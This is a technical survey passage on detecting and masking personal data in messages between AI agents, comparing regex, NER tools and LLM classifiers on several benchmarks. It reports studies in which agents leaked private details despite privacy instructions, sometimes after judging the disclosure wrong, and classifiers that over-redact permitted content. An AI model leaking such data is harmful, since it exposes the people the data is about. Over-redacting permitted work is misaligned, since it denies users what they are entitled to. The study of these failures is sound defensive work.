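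Jathanna (2026) measured the two parts separately in SurrogateShield, a program that replaces personal data in chatbot queries with invented values of the same type. It runs patterns and checksums first, then spaCy, then a second small NER model. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. On 1,060 synthetic queries, the patterns alone scored 65.1%. Adding spaCy raised this by 31.5 points, mostly because it found people, places and organisations that the patterns had missed. The second model added 0.8 points. Jathanna tuned the thresholds on the same queries, so the final score is probably too high, but tuning is unlikely to explain a gain as large as spaCy's.

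The scores that come with the spans are less informative than they seem. Where spaCy gave no probability, Jathanna assigned a fixed value for each type, such as 0.88 for every person, so a threshold keeps either all of those names or none. In Stantchev's test, raising Presidio's minimum score from 0.3 to 0.7 changed F1 only from 0.899 to 0.898, so a developer probably can't tune this filter by adjusting its threshold.

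### The résumé test

Yashwant and colleagues compared their regex filter with three designs that add NER. One runs all of Presidio. Another uses Presidio only for people's names and regex for everything else. The third, which they call the fast hybrid, runs spaCy's NER component alongside regex, without Presidio. All three keep the regex filter's search for the résumé owner's name.

The test set was 100 synthetic résumés with 900 personal values to remove and 600 business terms, such as employers and skills, to keep. The regex filter found 800 of the personal values (88.9% recall), 600 with its patterns and 200 by searching for the owner's name. The three designs with NER found all 900, including the 100 names of references that regex missed, one on each résumé. They also kept all the business terms, and took a median of 13 to 38 milliseconds per résumé.

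The perfect score was measured on only five names. The generator drew every reference from this pool, so the 100 regex misses and 100 NER successes are the same names repeated about twenty times each. The résumés also share one layout and average only 523 characters. Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and expect all their designs to have some misses on real text.

Avoiding false alarms took manual work. spaCy marked section headings as people, along with the "jack" in "pallet jack", a tool for moving goods. The researchers wrote a stop-list that drops any person span containing such a word, and they cut spans that ran over a line break into the address below. They wrote these fixes for the same kind of résumé they tested on. A stop-list also creates misses, since one that contains "jack" will let through the name of a job reference called Jack Miller.

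The placeholders are numbered so that the recipient can tell people apart after masking. "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" both become PERSON_1, but "Andre" alone becomes PERSON_2, so an agent that receives the masked text could mistake one man for two.

### Payment requests from agents

Stantchev's test is closer to messages between agents because an agent sends the text to an outside party. The x402 protocol lets an agent pay for a web resource as part of requesting it. Each payment request carries the address of the resource, a description and a reason. This text goes to the seller's server and a payment intermediary before any money moves, and the protocol doesn't require either to delete it.

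Stantchev generated 2,000 sets of these fields for seven kinds of use, such as medical and financial services, and placed 875 labelled values in them. He then ran 42 configurations of a filter, varying the types of data, the threshold, and whether it used regex alone or Presidio with spaCy. A detection counted if it overlapped a labelled value of the same type. With all types switched on and a threshold of 0.5, the results were:

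| Type | Values | Recall, regex alone | Recall, Presidio with spaCy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, bank accounts, cards and SSNs | 522 | 100% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 32 | 78.1% | 96.9% |
| People's names | 321 | 0% | 55.1% |
| All | 875 | 62.5% | 83.4% |

NER accounts for almost all of the 21-point gain. The rates correspond to 183 more values found, 177 of them names. The other six were phone numbers, which Presidio's broader phone pattern may have found without spaCy. Precision fell from 100% to 97.2% because of 21 false alarms, all for people's names.

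More than half of the name forms in the test were deliberately hard to detect. A web address such as /records/john-smith/summary has no capital letters and no sentence around the name, which leaves spaCy with few cues. spaCy also tended to miss "J.Smith", "Garcia, Maria" and "Aisha" on its own. It reliably found only full names in running text. Stantchev suggests splitting addresses at hyphens, underscores and dots before running the model, but he did not test this.

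He was testing his own product, and his text came from templates with a small pool of values. It is also unclear why the set has 875 labels when each of the 722 samples with personal data was supposed to contain one value. None of this is likely to explain the low recall on names, the result least favourable to his filter.

The résumé and payment tests both used the spaCy model en_core_web_lg, which found every reference on the résumés and 55% of the names in payment requests. Jathanna ran Presidio with the same model, and it found 94% of the names in chatbot queries, which are mostly full sentences. The text around a name has a large effect on whether the model finds it.

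### Why the PIIBench scores are so low

*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) reports far worse results for the same tools. It merges ten public datasets of news, encyclopedia text, synthetic personal data and financial filings, and converts their labels into 48 types. Jha ran eight published detectors on 1,398 records with 3,383 labelled entities. A prediction counted as correct only if its boundaries and type matched the label exactly. Presidio did best, with an F1 of 0.139.

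Those low scores are weak evidence that existing detectors hardly work, because many of the labels have little to do with privacy. The largest type, with 873 of the 3,383 entities, consists of items from company accounts, such as revenue and assets. Presidio and spaCy score zero on it, as expected, since neither is meant to find revenue figures.

Other labels cause sensible answers to be scored as errors. PIIBench counts a person's age, height and eye colour as PERSON, while some of its source datasets have a separate NAME type for names. A detector that marks such a name as PERSON gets both a miss and a false alarm. The credit card type includes the card issuer's name, so "Visa" counts as a credit card. Some sources mark first and last names as two entities. A detector that returns "John Smith" as one span would then get two misses and a false alarm, although a filter using it would mask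 the whole name.

Emails are easy to detect, and Presidio's F1 on them was above 99% in Jathanna's test and 100% in Stantchev's, but only 13% in Jha's test on PIIBench. Email addresses look much the same in every dataset, so most of that difference must come from the labels or from how Jha matched predictions to them.

Jha (2026) later found, in *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity*, that the original software had misread the labels of one source, NVIDIA's Nemotron. On a corrected version of the data with 82 types, Presidio scored 0.142 and the best published detector scored 0.172. A model that Jha trained on the same ten sources scored 0.648.

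That margin is hard to interpret because the corrected version still has several names for the same thing, such as PHONE and PHONE_NUMBER, and three types for payment cards. A model trained on these sources can learn which dataset uses which name, but a detector that wasn't trained on them can't. The trained model's recall of 0.666 on all types, against 0.120 for Presidio, suggests that training on varied data helps. However, some of the gain comes from learning the labelling conventions of the ten datasets, which wouldn't help a hospital.

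Jha does not separate how much of the gap comes from labels, domain and language. Language cannot explain it, since PIIBench uses only English records. Hsu and Berlin show how large the effect of labels can be. They had a language model relabel two benchmarks from a written definition of each type, then scored the same predictions against the old and new labels. Their own detector's recall on SSNs was 92.3% under the new labels and 23.7% under the old. The old labels assigned types to strings that nothing in the text identified. For example, one marks the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number.

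They trained their detector on their own definitions, which therefore favour it, so 92.3% can't be taken as the true figure. Two other language models agreed with the new labels in about 70% of a sample of disputed cases. But the score changed by 69 points with the same predictions, which is more than most differences between detectors, and a developer can't tell from a PIIBench score of 0.14 how many names a filter would miss.

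### Privacy Filter across domains and languages

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages without training it on any of them. Exact boundaries counted here too. These are some of the English results:

| Benchmark | Kind of text | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | General synthetic text | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
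| Kiji | Customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Gretel | Financial documents | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| SPY | Medical consultations | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |

Privacy Filter beats Presidio on every row, but its F1 falls by almost half from general to medical text. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model that Uppala prompted to list all personal data, overtakes Privacy Filter on the last two rows. The GLiNER model was a general one from 2024, and versions trained for personal data might do better.

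On the medical text, Privacy Filter had a recall of 81.8% and a precision of 32.4%, so about two-thirds of its alarms were wrong by SPY's labels. SPY counts only data about the person who wrote the question, so masking the name of a patient's doctor counts as an error. De Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter further on 1% of SPY's training data. Token-level precision rose from 41.4% to 88.8%, while recall rose much less, from 79.5% to 87.1%. With 10% of the data, F1 reached 0.962. Evidently the model could already find the data and mainly had to learn which people SPY counts.

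This is encouraging for a developer whose policy differs from OpenAI's, such as a hospital that wants to mask relatives but not patients, though it requires labelled examples. Uppala also trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, to detect personal data without classifying it by type. It outperformed Privacy Filter without extra training on AI4Privacy after 500 labelled examples, and on the medical text after 1,000. Uppala scored XLM-RoBERTa more leniently, accepting spans that only overlapped the right answer, so it would probably need more examples to outperform Privacy Filter under equal scoring. He did not test how much Privacy Filter would improve with the same examples.

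On MultiCoNER, a benchmark of general text, Privacy Filter's F1 for people's names averaged 0.212 across seven Latin-script languages, 0.038 in Farsi and 0.027 in Ukrainian. Uppala advises against using the filter for non-Latin scripts. But De Bourcy and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.878 for Arabic and 0.895 for Russian on synthetic personal data, so script alone can't be the cause of the low scores.

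The two tests differ in language and in the kind of text, and perhaps most in whose names they contain. Uppala describes MultiCoNER as encyclopedic and news text, which is largely about public figures, whereas OpenAI trained the model to mark private people. The model's F1 on MultiCoNER was only 0.397 even in English. Uppala attributes the low scores to the change of domain and says that the types match, but "person" and "private person" are different types. A developer with Ukrainian or Farsi messages has no good evidence that the filter works on them and would have to test it.

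*REDACT* (2026), a benchmark with 51 types in 25 languages, points out that no earlier public benchmark records whether a text actually discloses a value or only mentions a hypothetical or partly hidden one. This affects all these scores. If an agent writes "enter the SSN in the form 123-45-6789", a detector may get credit for marking the number even though the message discloses nothing.

### What NER misses

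De Bourcy and colleagues measured how much Privacy Filter depends on words that announce a value. They wrote the same kinds of values with a clue in front ("This is my home landline number: ..."), with the clue after the value, and with no clue at all. Recall by type was:

| Type | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
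| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Password or key | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

Named-entity recognition relies least on surrounding clues when labelling names, so it suits a filter that leaves other types to regex. It is clearly weak at recognising phone numbers without such clues. In the test message, only the word "on" suggests that "555-0123" is a phone number, while the label "SSN" identifies the number after it. Agents tend to drop such labels when they repeat a record's contents, so this weakness is likely to matter more in their messages than in forms.

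Recall also falls when the clue to what a number means is far from the number. One test text says early on that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, then gives the number much later as the value of "marigold". Privacy Filter missed the number more often as the text between the two grew longer. The same problem would arise if an agent explained a reference code in one message and used it in the next. A filter that reads one message at a time would not see the explanation when it checked the code.

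Rare names are a known problem, but there are few measurements of it. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter can miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and names that appear mainly with a title. They add that it is more likely to miss names that are rare in its training data, so it may protect some groups less than others. Yashwant and colleagues used names of varied origin, such as Okafor and Lindqvist, but most belonged to résumé owners, whom the filter found by looking up their names. Names and addresses vary far more between cultures than emails do. On Kiji's customer-support messages, Uppala reports that Privacy Filter scored 0.975 on emails, 0.394 on people and 0.304 on addresses.

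On a set of source code files, Privacy Filter's token-level recall for credentials was 96.5%, but its precision was 74.7%. Its F1 for whole credentials was only 0.617, partly because it often marked too much or too little of a key. A good regex marks the boundaries more reliably when a key has a fixed prefix and length.

### What NER mistakes for a name

Some false alarms come from words that look like names. Jathanna had to block about 30 words that spaCy kept mislabelling, including "Dr", "Mon", "Jan" and "GMT". Privacy Filter can mark public figures, places and common nouns when the context is unclear, and it can flag file hashes and sample keys as secrets. Other false alarms come from broad categories. Presidio's date recogniser marks any date, so only 51% of the dates it flagged in Jathanna's test were dates of birth. A filter that masked them all would remove the appointment date from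 a booking.

Named-entity recognition can mistake the names of software for the names of people. In Stantchev's payment requests, the filter replaced "SupportAgent" with a placeholder for a person. He considers this harmless because the payment still goes through. The mistake would do more damage in a message telling a coordinator which agent should act next, because the coordinator would receive "ask PERSON to confirm the booking". Filters probably make the same mistake with products that have human names.

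The names of a system's own agents and products are known in advance, so a developer can prevent many of these errors by having the filter exempt those exact strings before it masks anything. The exemption should cover the whole identifier, such as `SupportAgent`, and not its parts. If an agent is called Jordan, a general exemption for that word would also let through the name of every patient called Jordan.

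## LLM classifiers: judging what a message discloses

No NER label covers a phrase such as "does not want his employer to know". With an LLM classifier, a developer can write a rule in plain English, such as "remove anything that reveals the patient's health". The filter puts this rule into a prompt with the message and, usually, the roles of the sender and recipient. The model then writes its verdict as text.

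The developer chooses what form the verdict takes. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard model that returns only ALLOW or BLOCK. Some interfaces also report the probability of each word, which gives the filter a score to compare with a threshold. The judge in *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of dialogue between agents, checks a list of items and grades each disclosure as full if the message states every component of the item, and partial otherwise. If the filter masks text, the model must also return the exact words to remove.

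AG2 supplies a built-in prompt for detecting sensitive data if the developer only lists forbidden items. It can also use one model to check messages and another to rewrite them. Each rule covers a single pair of agents, so a custom prompt can describe what the recipient is supposed to do.

### Contextual integrity

Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who receives it and why. A postal address, for example, is appropriate in a delivery request but not in a request for product support. Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea in 2004 as the theory of contextual integrity, which treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on agents' tool calls, describes a flow by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), type of information, and transmission principle (the conditions under which sharing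 is allowed).

*NeuroFilter* (2026) simplifies such a rule to a function ψ(a, ρ), which equals 1 if an agent may disclose attribute a to a recipient with role ρ, and 0 if not. For John Smith, ψ(treatment, doctor) is 1 and ψ(treatment, scheduler) is 0. A regex or an entity type describes only the attribute, but developers can add the role by attaching each rule to a pair of agents, which is enough for an SSN.

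The wording alone isn't enough to judge the remark about antiretrovirals, or a message that also gives a phone number for John Smith's brother. Of the three kinds of filter, only an LLM classifier can also consider what a message means and whom it is about.

A filter can use an LLM without letting it make the final decision. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for document retrieval, applies contextual integrity through fixed rules and keeps the LLM out of the policy decision, so the same inputs always give the same result. Free text between agents has no labels for fixed rules to work on, but the LLM can identify what a message discloses, and ordinary code can then look up whether the recipient may have it.

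Someone still has to decide what is appropriate to disclose. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree about what counts as a privacy violation, so a developer can't expect the model's own standard to match the hospital's.

### A policy for the scheduling agent

A short policy for the test message could look like this:

```
The records agent is sending a message to the scheduling agent,
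which books appointments and does nothing else.

The scheduling agent may have the patient's name, one contact
number, and the date, time and place of the appointment.

It may not contain anything else about the patient, including identity and insurance numbers and any words that state or imply an illness, a treatment or the patient's private wishes.

List every piece of information about the patient. For each one,
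copy the exact words and return ALLOW or REMOVE.
```

The policy calls for these verdicts, although a particular model may return others:

| Words in the message | Expected verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| John Smith | ALLOW | Patient's name |
| SSN 123-45-6789 | REMOVE | Identity number |
| 555-0123 | ALLOW | One contact number |
| He has stopped his antiretrovirals | REMOVE | States a treatment and implies an illness |
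| does not want his employer to know | REMOVE | Private wish |

The list of permitted items protects the phone number, and the word "imply" covers the antiretrovirals. The rule against everything else covers facts that the developer didn't think of, such as the patient's debts.

The policy also doesn't say which rule takes priority when a permitted detail implies an illness. If the appointment is at an HIV clinic, for example, the model could reasonably return either verdict on a message that names the place. The developer should add a sentence that settles this.

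### Prompted models, guard models and trained detectors

The quickest way to build a classifier is to prompt a general model. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Model-agnostic PII detection with LLMs*, a repost of an article by Christophe Dupuy and Rahul Gupta of Amazon, compares nine detectors on five public datasets with 222,114 labelled items. The basic prompt defines fifteen categories of personal data in a line each and lists things not to flag. The extended prompt adds definitions and a few worked examples for categories specific to each dataset, such as job titles and cryptocurrency wallets. These are the F1 scores, with exact boundaries required:

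| Model | Common types, basic prompt | Common types, extended prompt | Extra types, basic prompt | Extra types, extended prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.6% | 83.1% | 12.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 79.4% | 83.5% | 9.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 79.4% | 83.8% | 12.5% | 72.5% |

Privacy Filter, which takes no prompt, scored 80.7% on the common types. The best general model scored only 2.4 points higher with the basic prompt, so a developer who only wants to find names and account numbers gains little from a prompted model. Prompted models are more useful for the extra types, where they reached 73 to 81% without any training. Their low starting scores on those types mean little, because the basic prompt didn't ask for them.

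A guard model is a language model trained to check content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, for example, reads a policy written by the developer. Wen and colleagues tested it and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a model trained to avoid harmful content, and neither protected privacy markedly better than its ordinary counterpart. They suggest that general training against harmful content doesn't teach a model subtle privacy norms, and that OpenAI's model relies on detailed written norms, which their experiment didn't supply. The result is therefore not a good guide to how gpt-oss-safeguard would perform with a policy like the one above.

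Small models can also learn to rewrite messages instead of judging them. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several users, places a cleaner model with four billion parameters between agents, so each agent receives only the cleaned version of the previous agent's message. The cleaner's instructions list which information to remove and which to replace with a less specific form that is still useful for the task.

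An LLM can also label training data for a smaller detector before deployment. Hsu and Berlin wrote what they call a constitution for each of twelve identifier types, setting out what belongs to the type, how much evidence it needs and where the span should end. GPT-5 Mini used these constitutions to label about 1.12 million examples from 77 datasets. Hsu and Berlin then trained a 141-million-parameter detector on the labels in 25 minutes, using four graphics processors.

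One component of the detector decides which types of information a message contains, and another marks the spans. The detector keeps only spans whose type the first component has found. At a low false-positive rate, it had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons with larger detectors under the new labels, and in 9 of 14 under the original labels.

This approach works well for a stable policy and a large volume of messages, since no large model has to process the live traffic. But changing the policy means labelling and training again, while a prompted model needs only a sentence of its prompt edited. The twelve types are all identifiers, so the test doesn't show whether a small detector could learn to recognise an implied diagnosis.

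### Why models send what they know is private

A sending agent can leak private information even when told to respect privacy, so an instruction may not be enough without a filter. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 493 cases of PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent has to write a message using sources that contain private information. GPT-4o correctly judged the information to be sensitive 98.0% of the time when asked directly, but it leaked private details in 33.1% of cases when it wrote the message with an instruction to be discreet.

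In the cases where the model leaked information, the researchers found that its reasoning rarely mentioned privacy. In one example, the model wrote that all the information was relevant and that it would now draft the email. The task didn't prompt the model to consider privacy the way the direct question did.

The 98% isn't an estimate of how well a separate filter would work, because the question identified a particular piece of information that a filter would first have to find in the message. The comparison does show that a model's ability to recognise a secret does little good unless something makes the model use it.

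Wang and colleagues' PrivacyChecker adds that step to the agent's prompt. Before answering, the agent lists each flow of information with the five properties of contextual integrity, then writes a verdict on each flow. The leak rate fell to 8.3% for GPT-4o, and from 36.1% to 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1. The messages became slightly less helpful, with GPT-4o's helpfulness score falling from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3.

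Writing out the verdicts reduced leaks from 11.4% of cases to 8.3% for GPT-4o, and from 30.6% to 15.9% for Qwen3-14B. This suggests that a filter should also have its model write a verdict on each item, especially if the model is small, because a one-word verdict on the whole message would skip this step.

So most of the improvement came from a structured self-check, without a second model. The case for a separate filter rests on the leaks that remained. Wang and colleagues examined all 36 of them for DeepSeek-R1:

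| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model judged the flow acceptable | 18 |
| The model judged correctly but leaked anyway | 11 |
| The model missed the flow | 3 |
| Other, including errors by the evaluator | 4 |

Software that acts on the verdict could have stopped the 11 leaks in the second row, because the agent could not have acted against its own judgement. Another test supports this. Even when the researchers told the models exactly which information was sensitive and not to reveal it, GPT-4o leaked in 4.3% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 9.8%. A second model might not fix the 18 misjudgements, though, since it could make the same ones.

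Wang and colleagues also compared places to put the check, using OpenAI's o3 model and 150 cases with live email and note-taking tools. In the version with two agents, one asks for information and the other replies by email. The leak rates were:

| Setting | No check | In the system prompt | In the email tool | As a separate tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 26.3% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| Two agents | 24.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 8.7% |

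The separate tool did best in one setting and worst in the other. With 150 cases, a difference of two percentage points is about three messages, so the test gives no reason to prefer any of the three. The agent's prompt tells it to call the checking tool before sending and to revise the draft if the tool finds a leak, but the agent still sends the email itself, so the test doesn't cover an enforced filter.

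### What the checker should see

A separate model can also perform badly because of its input. Wen and colleagues simulated an agent that holds someone's personal data while another agent asks for both permitted and forbidden items. They compared a privacy instruction in the sending agent's prompt, a guard model that could block that agent's actions, and an instructor model that advised the agent before it wrote.

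| Defence | Private items withheld | Permitted items shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 81.2% |
| Privacy instruction | 48.1% | 73.1% |
| Guard model | 47.0% | 82.0% |
| Instructor model | 75.9% | 86.9% |

The guard withheld no more than the simple instruction did, but it also didn't reduce the sharing of permitted items. The researchers traced the lack of improvement to the guard's reasoning. The guard read the whole history, including the message in which the owner had sent the data to the agent. Since nobody had blocked that message, the guard concluded that passing the data on was acceptable too.

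These figures come from 15 scenarios with five runs each, and the sending agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, so the exact rates could easily change. The mistake is still easy to imagine in a hospital, where the records agent received the diagnosis legitimately. A filter can avoid it by giving the classifier the policy, the message and the two roles, but not the history. But the classifier then can't understand a code word that the agents agreed on earlier.

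The instructor did much better because its advice shaped the message from the start. It never reads the finished message, so it isn't an outbound filter, but a developer could use it alongside one. When the guard blocked an action, it returned only an error about privacy violations. A filter that names the forbidden items would give the sending agent a better chance of revising the message acceptably.

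### Comparisons with regex and NER

*An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a system that combines regex with GPT-4o and covers 13 locales, including Poland, India and Brazil. Regex finds items with a fixed format, while GPT-4o finds names, addresses, usernames and passwords. If several patterns match the same number, GPT-4o uses the surrounding text to pick the type. It also checks short numbers that could be an age or a card's security code, using one sentence of context on each side.

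These extra steps raised the weighted F1 from 0.511 for the basic combination to 0.657. Recall was 0.605, compared with 0.437 for GPT-4o alone and 0.362 for NER models. Rajgarhia and colleagues report relative F1 gains of 82% over NER and 17% over GPT-4o, which imply F1 scores of about 0.36 for NER and 0.56 for GPT-4o.

The comparison with NER isn't very informative because, as Rajgarhia and colleagues acknowledge, those models mostly had labels for people, organisations and places and couldn't be expected to find national identity numbers. The comparison with GPT-4o alone is fairer because both systems use the same model, and it suggests that an LLM still benefits from regex on structured numbers. Even RECAP missed about 40% of the items, although the scoring required exact boundaries and so counted partial finds as misses.

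*Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, by Ji, Shen and colleagues, compared GPT-4o-mini with Presidio and Microsoft's commercial service Azure AI Language. They used 5,672 essays from an online course to train the model and 13,613 for the test. The labels covered students' names, personal web addresses, emails and phone numbers, and a detection counted only if its boundaries matched the label exactly.

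| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, standard spaCy model | 15.1% | 71.0% |
| Presidio, larger spaCy model | 20.9% | 83.7% |
| Azure AI Language | 24.6% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 65.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 60.4% | 95.9% |
| Fine-tuned, with a verifier | 88.9% | 80.2% |
| Fine-tuned, with a verifier that reasons first | 76.0% | 86.5% |

The prompted model missed more than Azure did but was more precise. Much of that advantage arose because only students' names counted as correct, so Presidio was wrong when it marked Jesus and Azure was wrong when it marked Bill Gates. GPT-4o-mini was prompted to look for students, but neither Microsoft tool had such an instruction. The advantage is still useful in a filter, because a policy often concerns only certain people.

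The verifier is a second fine-tuned model that reads each detected item in context and rejects those it classifies as harmless. It removed most of the false alarms but also discarded 453 of the 2,774 items that the first model had correctly detected. When the verifier reasoned before giving its verdict, it discarded 272 of them.

Fine-tuning also evened out the results for names of different origins. Presidio with the larger spaCy model found 76.5% of African names and 90.9% of names from the Americas, while the fine-tuned model found 97.5% and 97.9%. But the fine-tuned model did less well on unfamiliar text. In chats between teachers and students, it found 78.8% of the names, while the ordinary model, with three examples in the prompt, found 99.3%. After Ji and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model further on ten chat transcripts, it found 98.9%.

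GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024. Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77% of the most sensitive items in *REDACT*, the benchmark with 51 types, and GPT-4.1 found 74%, so each missed about a quarter. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, and only 2% of items that the text mentioned in part. Its low scores mainly reflect the limits of a fixed list, since it has no recogniser for many of the benchmark's types.

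These tests all concern lists of data types. The judge in *AgentCIScope* (2026) is closer to a contextual filter, because it decides whether an agent's actions leaked information that a written privacy contract protects. It agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of 157 protected attributes, and on 46 of 50 tasks as a whole. *AgentCIScope* attributes this agreement largely to the clear contracts. The judge was also given the attributes to look for, which is easier than applying a general ban on anything that implies an illness.

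### Unstable verdicts and misplaced spans

The policy's wording affects the verdict even when its meaning hardly changes. *Privacy Conductor* cites evidence that small variations can alter a model's judgement of whether an information flow is appropriate. The result can therefore change when an agent rephrases the same fact or a developer tidies up the prompt. A message can also contain instructions aimed at the classifier.

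The same message and policy can also produce different verdicts on different runs. Ji and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. This makes verdicts more consistent, though hosted models may still vary slightly. Unlike a corrected regex rule, which stays corrected, a new sentence in a policy can fix the verdict on one message and make the verdict on another wrong. A developer can check for this by keeping a set of labelled messages and rerunning them whenever the policy or the model changes.

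Masking also requires the position of each item in the message, and language models are bad at counting characters. Dupuy and Gupta therefore ask the model only for the exact text of each item and use software to search the message for it. However, a simple search for the surname "May" will also find the month. Models also return labels that are almost right, such as DATE where the prompt defines DATES. Dupuy and Gupta map these to the correct label where they can and mark the rest as unknown.

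Ji and colleagues instead have the model copy the whole text and put markers around each item, which shows which occurrence of "May" it has identified. The model may change something else while copying, but software can detect this by removing the markers and comparing the result with the original.

A model can also report an item that isn't in the message. Rajgarhia and colleagues saw GPT-4o return entities outside the set they had defined. *Capable but Careless* counts a leak claimed by its LLM judge only if the shared text strongly supports it. A filter can apply a similar check by discarding any item whose words don't appear in the message. That works for an SSN, but if the model answers "HIV status" for the test message, the filter would discard a correct verdict because the message doesn't contain that phrase. This is one reason the policy above specifies exact words.

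### Over-caution

A classifier can also remove too much, often because it is following its policy. Wang and colleagues tested an optional guideline that forbids precise dates, times and locations and requires redaction whenever the model is in doubt. Following it would remove the appointment time from a message to a scheduling agent. The guideline lowered GPT-4o's leak rate only from 8.3% to 7.3% and made no difference for Qwen3-14B, so a policy written for a particular recipient seems better than a general list of sensitive topics.

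Models also differ in how they treat doubtful cases. To protect against leaks, Ji and colleagues prompted one verifier to think carefully before rejecting an item, but it still rejected about one in six correct detections. A cautious phrase in the prompt evidently does not reliably control the balance between misses and false alarms.

### Where the classifier runs

The classifier has to read John Smith's second sentence to decide whether it is private. If the model runs on another company's servers, the filter sends that company the diagnosis even when it blocks the sentence from reaching the scheduling agent. Under contextual integrity, this is a separate information flow because the recipient is different, and the hospital needs a reason and an agreement for it.

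Running the model on the hospital's own hardware avoids this and need not reduce accuracy much. Dupuy and Gupta report that gpt-oss-20b scored 81.6% on a server they managed and 81.3% through Amazon's hosted service. Gemma 4 E4B, a much smaller model, scored about two points lower with the basic prompt. The hospital could instead use regex to mask known identifiers before calling a hosted model, but the sentence about antiretrovirals would still be sent outside the hospital.

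The filter's logs need the same protection. AG2 logs the start of each message it checks and the text that triggered the rule, including John Smith's phone number. An LLM classifier that explains its verdict can state the diagnosis more plainly in the log than the message did. Developers should therefore log the type of violation and the rule, but omit the quoted text and the explanation unless everyone who can read the log is entitled to see the patient's record.

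## False alarms and where to set the threshold

Every kind of filter flags some harmless content. A broad regex masks order numbers, spaCy labels "SupportAgent" as a person, and a cautious LLM removes appointment times. The damage depends on both the false-positive rate (FPR) and how rare real violations are. If nearly all messages are harmless, even a low FPR can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

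### From recall to precision

Suppose that agents send N messages and that a share b of them, the base rate, contains forbidden content. A filter with recall r catches rbN of those messages. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and a filter with FPR f flags f(1 − b)N of them. Precision is the correct alarms divided by all alarms, so N cancels out:

```
precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))
```

For a system that sends 100,000 messages a day and a filter with 95% recall, the formula gives these results:

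| Base rate | FPR | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1,900 of 2,000 | 980 | 66.0% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 1,900 of 2,000 | 98 | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 95 of 100 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 95 of 100 | 100 | 48.7% |

At least half of the alarms are correct only if r/f is at least (1 − b)/b. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, calculates that at a base rate of 1%, recall must be at least 99 times the FPR. At a base rate of 0.1%, recall must be at least 999 times the FPR, and since recall cannot exceed 100%, the FPR can be at most about 0.1%. Perfect recall would raise the precision in the third row only from 8.7% to 9.1%, so when violations are rare, a developer gains much more by reducing false alarms.

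*HALLMARK* (2026) reports how the base rate affects the precision of LLMs that check citations in scientific papers. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4.0% of the ones GPT-5.1 flags are bad. The base rate doesn't change which tool is more precise, because that depends only on r/f, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. If both rates stay the same on new text, a benchmark can therefore show which of two filters will be more precise in use, but not how precise either will be.

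Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is not a useful measure here, because a filter that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate when the base rate is 0.1%.

### What a benchmark hides

Benchmarks for detecting personal data contain far more of it than ordinary messages do. PIIBench's test set has about three labelled items per record, and *Surprise Masking* (2026) reports that these items take up 5.6 million of the set's 35.4 million characters. Hsu and Berlin found phone numbers in only 0.41% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. When nearly every test message contains something sensitive, there are few harmless messages on which a detector could raise a false alarm.

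*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives an extreme example from economic data. One detector had a precision of 100% on a set where every case was positive and 91.0% on a set where 82% were. On a set with 10.5% positives, its precision was 18.3%, far below the 95.5% a user would expect from averaging the first two results. The detector's FPR was very high, at 36.1%, but it could not be measured on the first set because that set had no negatives. Any detector that raised an alarm there would have had perfect precision.

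The LLM judge that Ogundoyin and Ikram tested had a precision of 90.9%, but leaks made up 10.7% of the labelled sample. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of 7.7%. The FPR is also uncertain because it is based on three false alarms among 267 harmless texts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to just over 3%, so at a base rate of 2% the precision could be from about 37% to 89%.

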